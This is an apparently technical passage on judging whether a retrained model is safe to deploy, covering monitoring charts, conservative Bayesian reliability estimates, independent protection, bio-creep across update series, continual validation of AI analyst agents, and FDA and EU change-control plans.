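Late results can also bias the chart. Suppose a surgical unit operates on ten patients a day and tracks whether each one survives for 30 days. It can record a death when it happens but can't record a survival until day 30. Fifteen days after the switch, every patient with a final result has died, so a chart that used results as they came in would show a mortality rate of 100%. If the biologist labels the easy images first, the early results will instead make the algae model look too good.

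The safest solution is to enter every patient on day 30, whether they died on day 2 or are still alive, but this delays all the evidence by a month. A faster method compares the deaths so far with the number expected so far. If half of all deaths usually occur in the first week, a patient with a 10% risk counts as 0.05 expected deaths by the end of that week.

The staff can also watch signals that arrive immediately, such as how often operators correct a dose by hand. If they keep the old model running silently after the switch, a sudden rise in disagreements between the two models shows them which cases to examine first. The rise can't show which model is right, so it should prompt a check rather than an automatic return to the old model.

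### Monitors tuned to the old model

A monitor can fail after an update, even if the new model is better, because its limits come from the old model's records and the new model may produce a different pattern of results. Bourazas gives the example of a chart with an average run length of 200. If the standard deviation doubles while the average stays the same, the chart raises an alarm after about 15 observations. That alarm may be useful, but staff who read it as a drop in the average will look for the wrong fault. If the new model makes the index steadier, a chart with limits based on the old standard deviation will take longer than necessary to detect a drop.

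The staff should re-estimate the standard deviation and autocorrelation once the new model has run for a few months, but they should keep the old model's level as the reference until the sequential test or a trial has shown that the new model is good enough. If the new model is 5 points worse and they take its first months as normal, that worse level will become the chart's standard from then on.

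Confidence thresholds need the same attention. Many systems let a model act alone when its reported confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and send other cases to a person. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested such thresholds on models that choose among written options, such as which department should handle a message. The threshold was meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy on the cases the model decided alone. When Brom set it from the accuracy observed in a sample, the guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. It held in all 190 when Brom used a method that allowed for chance error in the sample.

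A limit that worked on one kind of data often failed on another. One model's limit, set on English text to ensure 95% accuracy, met that target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions. When drifting conditions made the model worse, resetting the limit every period met the target most often. That last finding is exploratory, and Brom changed the data but kept the same type of model. Still, retraining a model is at least as good a reason to check the limit again. The staff can do this during shadow running, before the new model acts.

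The team should also test the alarms, because an alarm that worked with the old model may read a field that the new software no longer fills in. For the index, they can take stored days, subtract 10 points from a chosen date onward, and measure how long the chart takes to signal the drop. For the sensors, they can feed a false reading into a test copy of the system and check that the message reaches the engineer on duty.

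### How much harm comes before the alarm

The expected loss before an alarm is the size of the drop multiplied by the delay. The table gives approximate figures for the example plant, using residuals to correct for autocorrelation. Each chart raises a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. The standard chart has a reference value of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and the sensitive one is tuned to a 5-point drop.

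| Drop in the index | Standard chart: delay | Index points lost | Sensitive chart: delay | Index points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 110 days | 550 | 69 days | 345 |
| 10 points | 28 | 280 | 27 | 270 |
| 20 points | 7 | 140 | 12 | 240 |
| 30 points | 3 | 90 | 7 | 210 |

With either chart, a small drop does more total damage than a large one because it goes unnoticed for so much longer. The sensitive chart limits the damage from small drops but reacts more slowly to large ones. The plant can run both if it accepts up to twice as many false alarms.

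Suppose a hospital treats eight sepsis patients a day, 10% of whom normally die, and a new model raises that to 12%. A chart tuned to this increase, with a false alarm every 1,000 days, would take about 124 days to detect it, and by then about 20 more patients would have died than under the old model. If the new model instead doubled mortality to 20%, a chart tuned to that increase would detect it in about 13 days, after about 11 extra deaths. If each patient's outcome took 30 days to learn, the delay would add about 5 deaths in the first case and 24 in the second.

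The staff can calculate these losses before the switch. If the result is unacceptable, they need limits that prevent the harm directly, a faster signal, or a smaller first step, because a better chart would only partly shorten the delay in detecting harm. No chart would help with the plant's serious breaches, because they are too rare to show a trend before the damage is done.

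## What can be claimed about rare disasters

A good average index is little guide to how often the example plant will have a serious breach. Suppose an analyst treats a breach as a day 31 points below normal, which a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 produces about once in 1,000 days. If a new model halves the standard deviation, the expected rate falls to one breach in about ten million years. But the curve describes only ordinary days. If the new software mishandles the rare case in which two sensors fail together, a breach will happen the next time both fail, however steady the index has been.

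Software failures often come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. So although engineers might extrapolate from a steel beam's good results in mild conditions to severe ones, they can't do the same with software.

### The rule of three

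Call a day without a serious breach a clean day. If the chance of a breach is *r* each day and the days are independent, the chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* when *r* is small. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

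After 190 clean days under the new model, the upper bound on the breach rate is 3/190, or about one breach in 63 days. That is 16 times the old model's rate. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, the plant needs about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years. If one breach occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4,700 days, or 13 years.

A new model exactly as good as the old one would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 days without a disaster. To have an 80% chance of passing, the new model would need a true disaster rate of about one in 13,000 days.

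The same calculation applies to large fleets. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of thousands of cars can accumulate those miles faster than a single plant can accumulate the equivalent operating time.

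### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter targets, such as the requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of at least *s* more failure-free hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). This chance is one half when *s* equals *t*, so the assessor would have to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

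By the same formula, 190 clean days at the example plant give the new model only a 50% chance of another 190. The old model, which is known to average one breach in 1,000 days, has an 83% chance of going 190 days without one. A trial with no breaches, taken alone, therefore justifies less confidence in the new model than the staff already have in the old one.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, so it isn't enough to show that disasters will be rare. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyze, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fix removes a smaller risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there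 is no limit to how much worse that could make the system.

Strong confidence therefore has to come partly from what the assessor knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence about the design or the developers could add enough confidence, and recommended building systems that don't need such reliable software. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed higher reliability had to add separate protection.

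### How far the old record counts

The staff know something before the trial because the old model has run for years. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much of such a record an assessor may count toward a replacement's reliability. They measure reliability by the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act. At the example plant, each day can count as one demand and each serious breach as a failure.

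Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a *prior*, which states how likely each possible failure probability seemed before the test. Few people can justify one in such detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability *p* and is confident to degree *c* that the new one is no worse. If the new system is no worse, its failure probability could still be as high as *p*. If it is worse, the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, so it could fail every time. The worst-case expected probability of failure is

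*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.9, this is 0.0009 + 0.1, or about 0.10. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new model is no worse can't rule out an expected rate of one breach every ten days. With *c* = 0.99, the result is about 0.011, still 11 times the old rate. Even if the old model had only one breach in 100,000 days, the result for *c* = 0.9 would still be about 0.10, because almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

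The old rate is uncertain too. From four breaches in ten years, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one in 400 days. Littlewood and colleagues therefore also consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001. Even if this assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, its worst-case failure probability is 0.011.

### What clean days under the new model add

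A system that fails every time would fail its first test, so a short run without failures greatly improves these figures. The table shows the worst-case expected probability of a breach per day, with 1% doubt about the old record. Littlewood and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 1,000 failure-free demands at the two higher levels of confidence, and the rest follow from their formula.

| Clean days under the new model | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.99 |
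|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 190 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

After ten clean days, the worst case at *c* = 0.9 is a model that might fail about one day in ten, because such a model still has a 37% chance of ten clean days. Longer clean runs rule out lower failure rates.

The expected probability in the 190-day row is low, but it is an average. At *c* = 0.5, the figure of 0.0025 includes a 22% chance that the new model causes a breach about once in 130 days, nearly eight times the old rate. The rule of three produces a much higher figure for the same trial because it gives an upper bound and uses no prior belief.

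No number of clean days brings the result below 0.001. The assessor has said only that the old system is probably no worse than 0.001 and that the new one is probably no worse than the old, so both could be at exactly 0.001. A stronger claim needs a stronger belief about the old system. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, the worst case after 10,000 clean demands at *c* = 0.9 falls to 0.000037. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules it out for self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. The same objection applies to a learned dosing model.

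### A cautious-looking shortcut that is too optimistic

Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the old system's whole range of plausible failure probabilities as the prior for the new system can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This choice seems cautious because it treats a better system as if it were only as good as the old one.

Suppose the old model's daily failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. If the assessor uses this as the prior for the new model, 100 days without a failure nearly rule out 1 in 10, and the expected daily failure probability falls to about 0.0001. But the new model could be better than the old one and still fail often. Suppose its daily failure probability is 1 in 100 if the old model's is 1 in 10, and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. The new model is then never worse than the old one, but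 if its failure probability is 1 in 100, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 days without a failure. After 100 such days, there is still a 27% chance that its failure probability is 1 in 100, so the expected value is about 0.0028, or 27 times the estimate that used the old model's prior.

A partial improvement can therefore make an obvious fault hard to find. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 demands without a failure is about 0.000026, while the shortcut gives 0.000009.

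### When a longer record stops helping

If there is any doubt that the new version is an improvement, the old version's record is weaker evidence of the new version's safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a self-driving car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Combined with 90% prior confidence that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers, this record is enough to claim with 95% confidence that the old version is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many more fatality-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

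| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because it starts with only the confidence it inherits from the old version. In the worst case that is 70%, compared with the 90% confidence the old version started with in its own design. If the evidence for the original design still applies, the assessor should state it directly for the new version.

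Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, found that as the old system's record gets longer, the amount of testing the new system needs first falls and then rises without limit. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old system is nearly perfect. The assessor's remaining doubt leaves open the possibility that the old system is nearly perfect and the new one just misses its target, and this possibility gets more weight as the record grows. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience wouldn't support such a belief. They answer that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out, so an assessor with evidence against it should add that evidence.

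*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) illustrates how much old evidence can count after conditions change. In its example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper names retraining as another change that casts doubt on old evidence, but leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

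### Clean days that are not separate tests

All these calculations treat the days as independent tests. If the plant's breaches happen only in severe storms, and a severe storm comes about once in five years, then 3,000 clean days contain only one or two real tests. A faulty breach detector would also produce a clean record.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how a small doubt about whether tests are independent affects confidence that a nuclear protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. When the assessor allowed a 5% chance that successes tend to cluster, the worst-case confidence rose as failure-free tests accumulated, peaked, and then fell toward zero.

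The fall happens because a very long clean run suggests that the tests aren't independent. If they are independent, even a system that meets the target, with a failure probability of 1 in 20,000, has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 of them. If every test instead repeats the result of the first, a system that just misses the target passes them all with a probability of almost 0.9999. The clean run therefore favors repeated tests of a system that misses the target over independent tests of one that meets it. An assessor doesn't have to accept this worst case, but should look for reasons the tests might repeat one another. At the plant, that means counting storms as well as days and testing the breach detector on a known bad sample.

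Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier result about how to count demands after a fault is fixed. Keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count at zero, which engineers may think is strict. In their example, the assessor must show a 99% chance that a system will handle the next 46 demands without failing. With a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. If the assessor specifies only some features of that prior and assumes the worst case that fits them, the requirements rise to 46,861 and 52,320.

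### How confident can anyone be in a retrained model?

The method needs a value for *c*, and the evidence for that value depends on what has changed. Salako and colleagues discuss several kinds of improvement.

If engineers fix a known defect and change nothing else, the new system should avoid some of the old failures and keep the old successes. The remaining doubt depends on how often such fixes have made similar systems worse. The argument that the new system is no worse is even stronger when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, because the combined system then fails dangerously only in situations where the old system would have failed too. This holds whatever the old failure rate was, apart from a small risk that the monitor itself causes trouble.

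A better development method is weaker evidence that an update has made disasters less likely. The method may produce better systems on average, but the new system could be an unusually poor result of it, or the old system an unusually good result of a poor method.

Retraining resembles a change of method much more than a repair. It can alter the model's response to every input, including those the old model handled well. In language models, changing only the random seed has caused failures on cases that earlier models got right. If the new model comes from another run of the same training process on similar data, there is no reason to expect either model to be safer, and *c* should be about 0.5. Fresh data may justify a higher *c* for ordinary conditions, but it rarely contains many disasters.

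The plant's history of updates could raise *c*, but only slowly. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a method and then sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that it succeeds next time as (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eighteen successful retrainings would justify a confidence of 0.95, and 98 would justify 0.99. "Successful" here means no worse on serious breaches, which the plant would need years to establish for each update.

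Using *c* = 0.99 for a retrained model therefore needs a specific argument. Replay and shadow running can support such an argument for the situations they cover, such as the storms in the plant's records. If the argument is only that the model has a higher average score, the staff should also calculate the result with *c* = 0.5 and see whether they would still approve the update.

### Stress tests

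A simulator can run both models through far more storms than will occur at the plant. Suppose storms make up 2% of days, and the old model has a breach on one storm day in 30 and one calm day in 3,000. Its overall rate is then about one breach per 1,000 days, which is the plant's usual rate. If half the simulated days are storms, breaches become about 17 times as frequent. About 180 simulated days without a breach would then be as informative as 3,000 ordinary days without one.

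This shortcut assumes that storms raise the new model's failure rate by as much as they raised the old one's. If retraining has created a fault that appears only in calm, cold water, testing in storms will miss it. If the staff know only that the simulated mix is no easier than real operation, they need the full 3,000 simulated days. A simulator can run that many quickly, but the result also depends on whether its storms behave like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought stress testing was much better at finding software faults than at measuring reliability.

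### Independent protection

Separate protection, such as the hard limits on the dose, can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the model requests a dangerous dose once in 1,000 days, and the protection misses one such request in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose gets through about once in 100,000 days. By the rule of three, the staff can check the protection's failure rate with about 300 successful tests, while testing the whole system would take about 800 years.

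The weakest assumption is that the model and its protection fail independently. Both may rely on the same sensor or have trouble with the same unusual water. If the protection misses 20% of the new model's dangerous requests, one gets through every 5,000 days. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

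Retraining a model can make its protection less effective, even if the protection itself hasn't changed. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Further training sometimes made the controller's own driving safer but the car as a whole less safe, because the monitor became less effective. The plant's staff should therefore test the protection against the new model's mistakes, since it may not handle them as well as it handled the old model's.

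### Near misses

*Near misses* are events that could have led to a disaster but did not, such as a dangerous dose that an operator corrected in time. They are more common than breaches, so a trial can compare how often they happen. Suppose the plant has 30 near misses for every serious breach, or about 6 near misses in 190 days. If the staff investigate when they count 11 or more in that time, a new model as good as the old one has about a 3% chance of triggering an investigation, while one that triples the rate of both near misses and breaches has about a 95% chance. Counting only breaches would reveal much less, because the worse model has a 57% chance of causing none in that time.

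Comparing near misses under the old and new models helps estimate the change in disaster risk only if near misses turn into breaches about as often under both. A new model might make fewer small errors but more extreme ones, so that near misses fall while breaches rise. The staff should check that they can describe how each type of near miss could lead to a breach, and look separately for routes to disaster that produce no near misses.

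After an intervention, analysts also can't observe what would have happened without it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes and doesn't collide with anything, though it might not have collided without braking either. Analysts have to reconstruct the alternative from data recorded before the intervention, and the result depends on their simulation. The paper also found that logs that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously. For every near miss, the plant should record the sensor readings, both models' proposed doses and what the operator did.

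### Claiming safety for a short period

The staff don't have to show that the new model will be safe for decades before they let it run next month. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this reasoning in the case of new aircraft. Test flights can't support a claim about the whole life of a design, but together with other evidence they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the failure-free operation is evidence for a claim about the next six.

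In the cautious case of *c* = 0.5, the example plant's worst-case expected breach rate after 190 clean days is 0.0025 a day. The expected chance of a breach in the next 30 days is therefore at most 7.5%, compared with 3% under the old model. For a full year, the limit is about 91%, which gives almost no assurance. The managers could reasonably approve another month if they would accept a 7.5% risk, but they need to decide again when it ends.

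## Approving a long series of updates

When a plant retrains its model every month, an approval rule that is safe for one update can be unsafe for a series. With the example plant's 5-point margin, a trial long enough to approve an equally good model 80% of the time will approve one that is 1 point worse 61% of the time. The margin permits that loss, but the next trial uses the slightly worse model as its baseline. After ten updates that each lose 1 point, the index is 10 points lower, twice the loss the staff meant to allow, even though each approval followed the rule.

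Statisticians call this *bio-creep*. The name comes from drug trials, where a new drug can sometimes be approved if it is not much worse than the one approved before it.

The staff could easily miss a cumulative loss in the plant's own trial results. Each trial measures the difference between two successive versions to within about 3.5 points either way. If the staff add up ten of these differences, the errors combine, and the total is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The measured changes could sum to zero even if the plant had lost 10 points.

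Requiring proof of improvement doesn't remove the problem. If each worthless update has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement, the chance that at least one of fourteen passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%. In a trial of this length, a worthless update that passed would appear at least 3 points better, and the plant would record that false gain as real.

### Six approval policies

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of medical software release updates without a separate review of each one, if they followed a procedure agreed in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six such procedures for software that gives yes-or-no diagnoses. They scored the software on *sensitivity* (the share of sick people it flags) and *specificity* (the share of healthy people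 it clears). They called an update acceptable if it improved at least one of these measures and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

The table gives the specificity under each policy in three of the simulations. The first two columns of figures are for the last approved version, and the third is the average over the whole period.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternate between decline and recovery | Proposals improve with more data (average) |
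|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals to proven gains | 78.2% | 79.9% | 85.8% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. About nine of these updates passed under the policy that compared each one only with the previous version, and both measures fell by about 7 points.

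Comparing each update with the first version prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation. The first model there was poor, so almost any later one could beat it, and the policy approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions already in use.

The last two policies require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They test it against the oldest version first and stop at the first failure. This fixed order makes it unnecessary to divide the permitted error rate among the comparisons.

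Feng and colleagues defined an error rate for each of these two policies. The *bad approval count* is the expected number of approvals, within a window of recent rounds, that are unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. They kept it below 0.2 over 15 rounds. The *bad approval and benchmark ratios* allow more errors when the maker keeps making real improvements. A *benchmark* is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The ratios divide the number of bad approvals and the number of false benchmarks, respectively, by one plus the number of benchmarks in the window. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easy to exploit, because a maker could raise that number by alternately submitting two nearly equal versions.

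The last column shows the drawback of this protection. When most updates were good, the two strict policies averaged 86% specificity, compared with 93% for approving everything. But all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%, because the strict ones caught up once a proposed update was enough of an improvement to pass. For a single high-stakes system, the protection seems well worth the delay.

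### When the best model keeps changing

These results assume fairly constant conditions. In another simulation, the ranking of the models changed over time, so a bad update could look good for a while. The policy that limits bad approvals finished with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for the first version left unchanged.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposed L2A ("learning to approve"), a method for changing conditions. L2A runs several weighted approval policies at once, from very cautious to very trusting. After every round, it multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−*λ* × loss), where the loss is that policy's average error in the round and *λ* sets how fast the weights change. At *λ* = 1.6, about the average in the simulations, if one policy's loss is 0.2 higher than another's, its weight falls by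 27% relative to the other's. L2A then combines the policies' choices by weight.

Earlier methods of this type guarantee only a result nearly as good as the best sequence of updates in hindsight. Feng points out that even this sequence may be arbitrarily poor. L2A therefore adds the option of making no prediction, which counts as a fixed, known loss, such as the cost of referring a patient to a doctor. It guarantees that the average loss will not exceed this fixed loss plus a margin, provided that conditions change only by a limited amount between rounds.

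Feng tested L2A on ten years of records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. Without updates, the first model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Installing every quarterly retrained model gave an average loss of 0.075, and using L2A gave about 0.08. In a simulation where conditions shifted whenever an update was approved, L2A learned to abstain more often.

Without the option to abstain, none of the policies in the study is necessarily safe under changing conditions, and neither is keeping the first model. The example plant can abstain by returning to conventional control, but then the only guarantee is that its average result won't be much worse than conventional control's. L2A also needs to know how every candidate would have performed in every round. The staff can learn this for the algae model by labeling the images, but not for the dosing model, because only one model's doses reach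 the water.

### What protection costs a single plant

**Keeping a fixed reference.** The plant can test each new version against both the last version and a fixed early one. If the three models take turns in three-day blocks, in random order, the same calculation that gave 230 days for two models gives about 370 days. The staff also have to keep the early version working, along with any sensors and software it needs. As the river changes, that version may become so poor that beating it is little evidence that a new version is good. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. The plant could choose a new reference version at each review.

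Dividing the margin among the updates requires much longer trials. To keep the total loss over ten updates within 5 points, the staff could allow each update to lose only half a point. A margin one-tenth as large takes 100 times as long to test, so even the 63-day trial would have to run for more than 17 years.

**Limiting the total risk.** Each trial has up to a 2.5% chance of approving a model that is more than 5 points worse. Over ten such models, the chance of approving at least one rises to as much as 22%. To keep this total within 5%, the staff can limit each trial's risk to 0.5% by raising the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.58. Each trial then takes 94 days instead of 63, since its length is multiplied by (2.58 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.49.

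This method requires a known number of updates. For an unlimited series, the shares must shrink so that their total never exceeds the budget. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) gives the example of making the *i*-th test's share proportional to *i*^(−1.6). With a 5% budget, the first update gets 2.2%, the second 0.7% and the tenth 0.05%. The tenth trial would take about 135 days, and the hundredth about 200. Balachandran's labeling method can also share one budget across an unlimited series of updates.

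Feng and colleagues keep the budget from running out by returning each test's share once the test leaves a 15-round window. Their limit therefore applies to any 15 consecutive rounds, not to the life of the system. At 230 days a round, 15 rounds would take more than nine years, so few shares would return while the same staff were in charge.

The plant needs the fixed reference as well as an error budget, because the budget alone does not prevent bio-creep. The budget limits the chance of approving a model that is worse than the margin allows, but ten successive models that are each 1 point worse than the one before are all within the margin.

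**Using fresh test data.** Engineers who see each test result will adjust the next version to do better on that test, and after several rounds the model may perform better on the recorded storms than on new ones. The plant can prevent this by keeping a different part of the records secret for each decision. But if it divides ten years of records among ten updates, each test covers only one year and may contain no severe storm. Live trials always provide fresh data, though only one day at a time.

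**Making fewer, larger updates.** A gain of 1 point takes 25 times as long to detect as a gain of 5, so a trial that takes 63 days for a 5-point gain would take more than four years for a 1-point gain. Five 1-point gains combined into one update would need only 63 days, if they add up. But the plant has to do without these gains while it waits for the combined update, and if that update fails, the staff won't know which change was at fault. A harmful change could also go unnoticed among four good ones.

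### Lifetime-valid updating

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, October 2026) combines a fixed reference, an error budget and fresh data. It concerns AI agents that analyze experiments and decide, for example, whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream as the original does. Developers often change such an agent's instructions, tools or underlying model, and a single change can greatly increase its errors. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, replacing one language model with a smaller one raised the false positive rate from 8% to 78%, against a target of 10%.

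Their method, *continual validation*, works as follows:

1. The developer proposes an update, and the validator freezes that version.
2. The validator simulates new datasets in which a positive finding would be wrong, such as studies of two drugs that are too different to count as equivalent.
3. It runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same datasets. Pairing them reduces the number of simulations needed.
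4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate in every scenario, such as a small study or one with many dropouts.
5. The new version goes into use only if every bound is at most 4.52%.

The total risk of ever approving a version above that limit is 0.5%. The method sets aside 0.1% for errors in the reference analysis and gives update *r* a share of 6 / (π²*r*²) of the remaining 0.4%. The first update gets 0.24% and the tenth gets 0.0024%. The shares never add up to more than 0.4%, however many updates follow. If the data resemble one of the simulated scenarios, the chance of a false positive in any future decision is at most 4.52% plus 0.5% of the remaining 95.48%, which is 5%.

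The method prevents bio-creep in the false-positive rate because every version has to meet the same absolute limit. A version can't pass just by being almost as good as its predecessor.

Sun and colleagues tested two agents. The first judged drug studies, and the second decided whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Power here is the chance that an agent makes a positive finding when one is correct. The table compares the agents' power with that of an ideal rule that was given each version's estimated error rate.

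| | Drug studies | Product launches |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false-positive rate with no validation | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Highest rate with continual validation | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of the ideal rule's power | 82% | 96% |

Accepting every update that seemed to increase power was no safer than having no check. In the product example, that rule approved a version with a false-positive rate of 82%. Reusing one fixed set of test studies approved versions with false-positive rates above 5% in four of the 20 drug-study runs. It worked well for product launches, where the fixed set happened to cover all the harmful changes.

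In one run, the language model proposed checking the shop's results every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the model devised a rule that allowed an early launch only when the p-value was very small.

The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In 690 other drug-study scenarios, the estimated false-positive rate exceeded 5% in up to 24, with a maximum of 5.8%. These results are reassuring, but a river is much harder to simulate than a study of two drugs. The example plant could require every version to keep the water within the warning band in a fixed share of newly simulated storms. This would be a useful test before a live trial, but the result would depend on the simulator and would not show how the model affects the real index.

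### How many updates the plant can judge

Each live trial needs the whole example plant, so the trials have to follow one another.

| Trial | Days | Complete trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized pairs of days | 63 | 5 |
| The same, with a 5% budget over ten updates | 94 | 3 |
| Three-day blocks, first day discarded | 230 | 1 (three in two years) |
| The same, with the budget | 343 | 1 |
| Three-day blocks with a fixed early version as well | 370 | Just under 1 |

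If the engineers retrain the model every month, two newer versions will be ready by the end of a 63-day trial, and seven by the end of a 230-day one. Putting the newest version into the trial each month would not help, because the result would be an average over several versions, as in the building-cooling trial. The staff should finish testing one version, then use replay and shadow running to choose the next candidate from the newer ones. Most versions will never get a live trial, and the training data of a version approved after the longer trial will be at least 230 days old.

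A plant that runs one trial after another spends half its time using a model that has not yet passed. If the candidates are on average 2 points worse than the old model, the plant loses an average of 1 point a day while testing continues, even if it rejects every candidate. The plant would do better to test updates less often unless the old model is getting worse or a candidate is likely to bring a large gain.

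If the old model has a dangerous fault, the staff can install a repaired version at once, without waiting for the next free slot, and watch it closely. But they should stop the current trial and later compare the repaired version with the fixed reference. Otherwise a series of emergency repairs could bypass the approval rule.

Models that only make predictions are much easier to keep up to date. In the earlier example of a river-level forecast, a paired comparison took 19 days, so the plant could complete 19 comparisons a year. It could also test several candidates on the same days, because none of them would affect the river. Each extra candidate would, however, need its own share of the error budget.

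### How regulators handle planned changes

The FDA's 2019 proposal led to the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a device maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one could allow bio-creep, so it should also require a comparison with the version the FDA reviewed.

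Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found these plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 83% of the plans included a protocol for making the changes and 72% included an assessment of the changes' impact. The researchers could not identify what kept other makers from using the plans.

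The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A maker can describe future changes in its first application and make them later without another approval. A *substantial modification*, which the first assessment did not foresee, needs a new approval. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain that planned changes can include retraining or support for a new scanner. Changes that alter the device's intended use or create new risks still need a full review in both the EU and the US.

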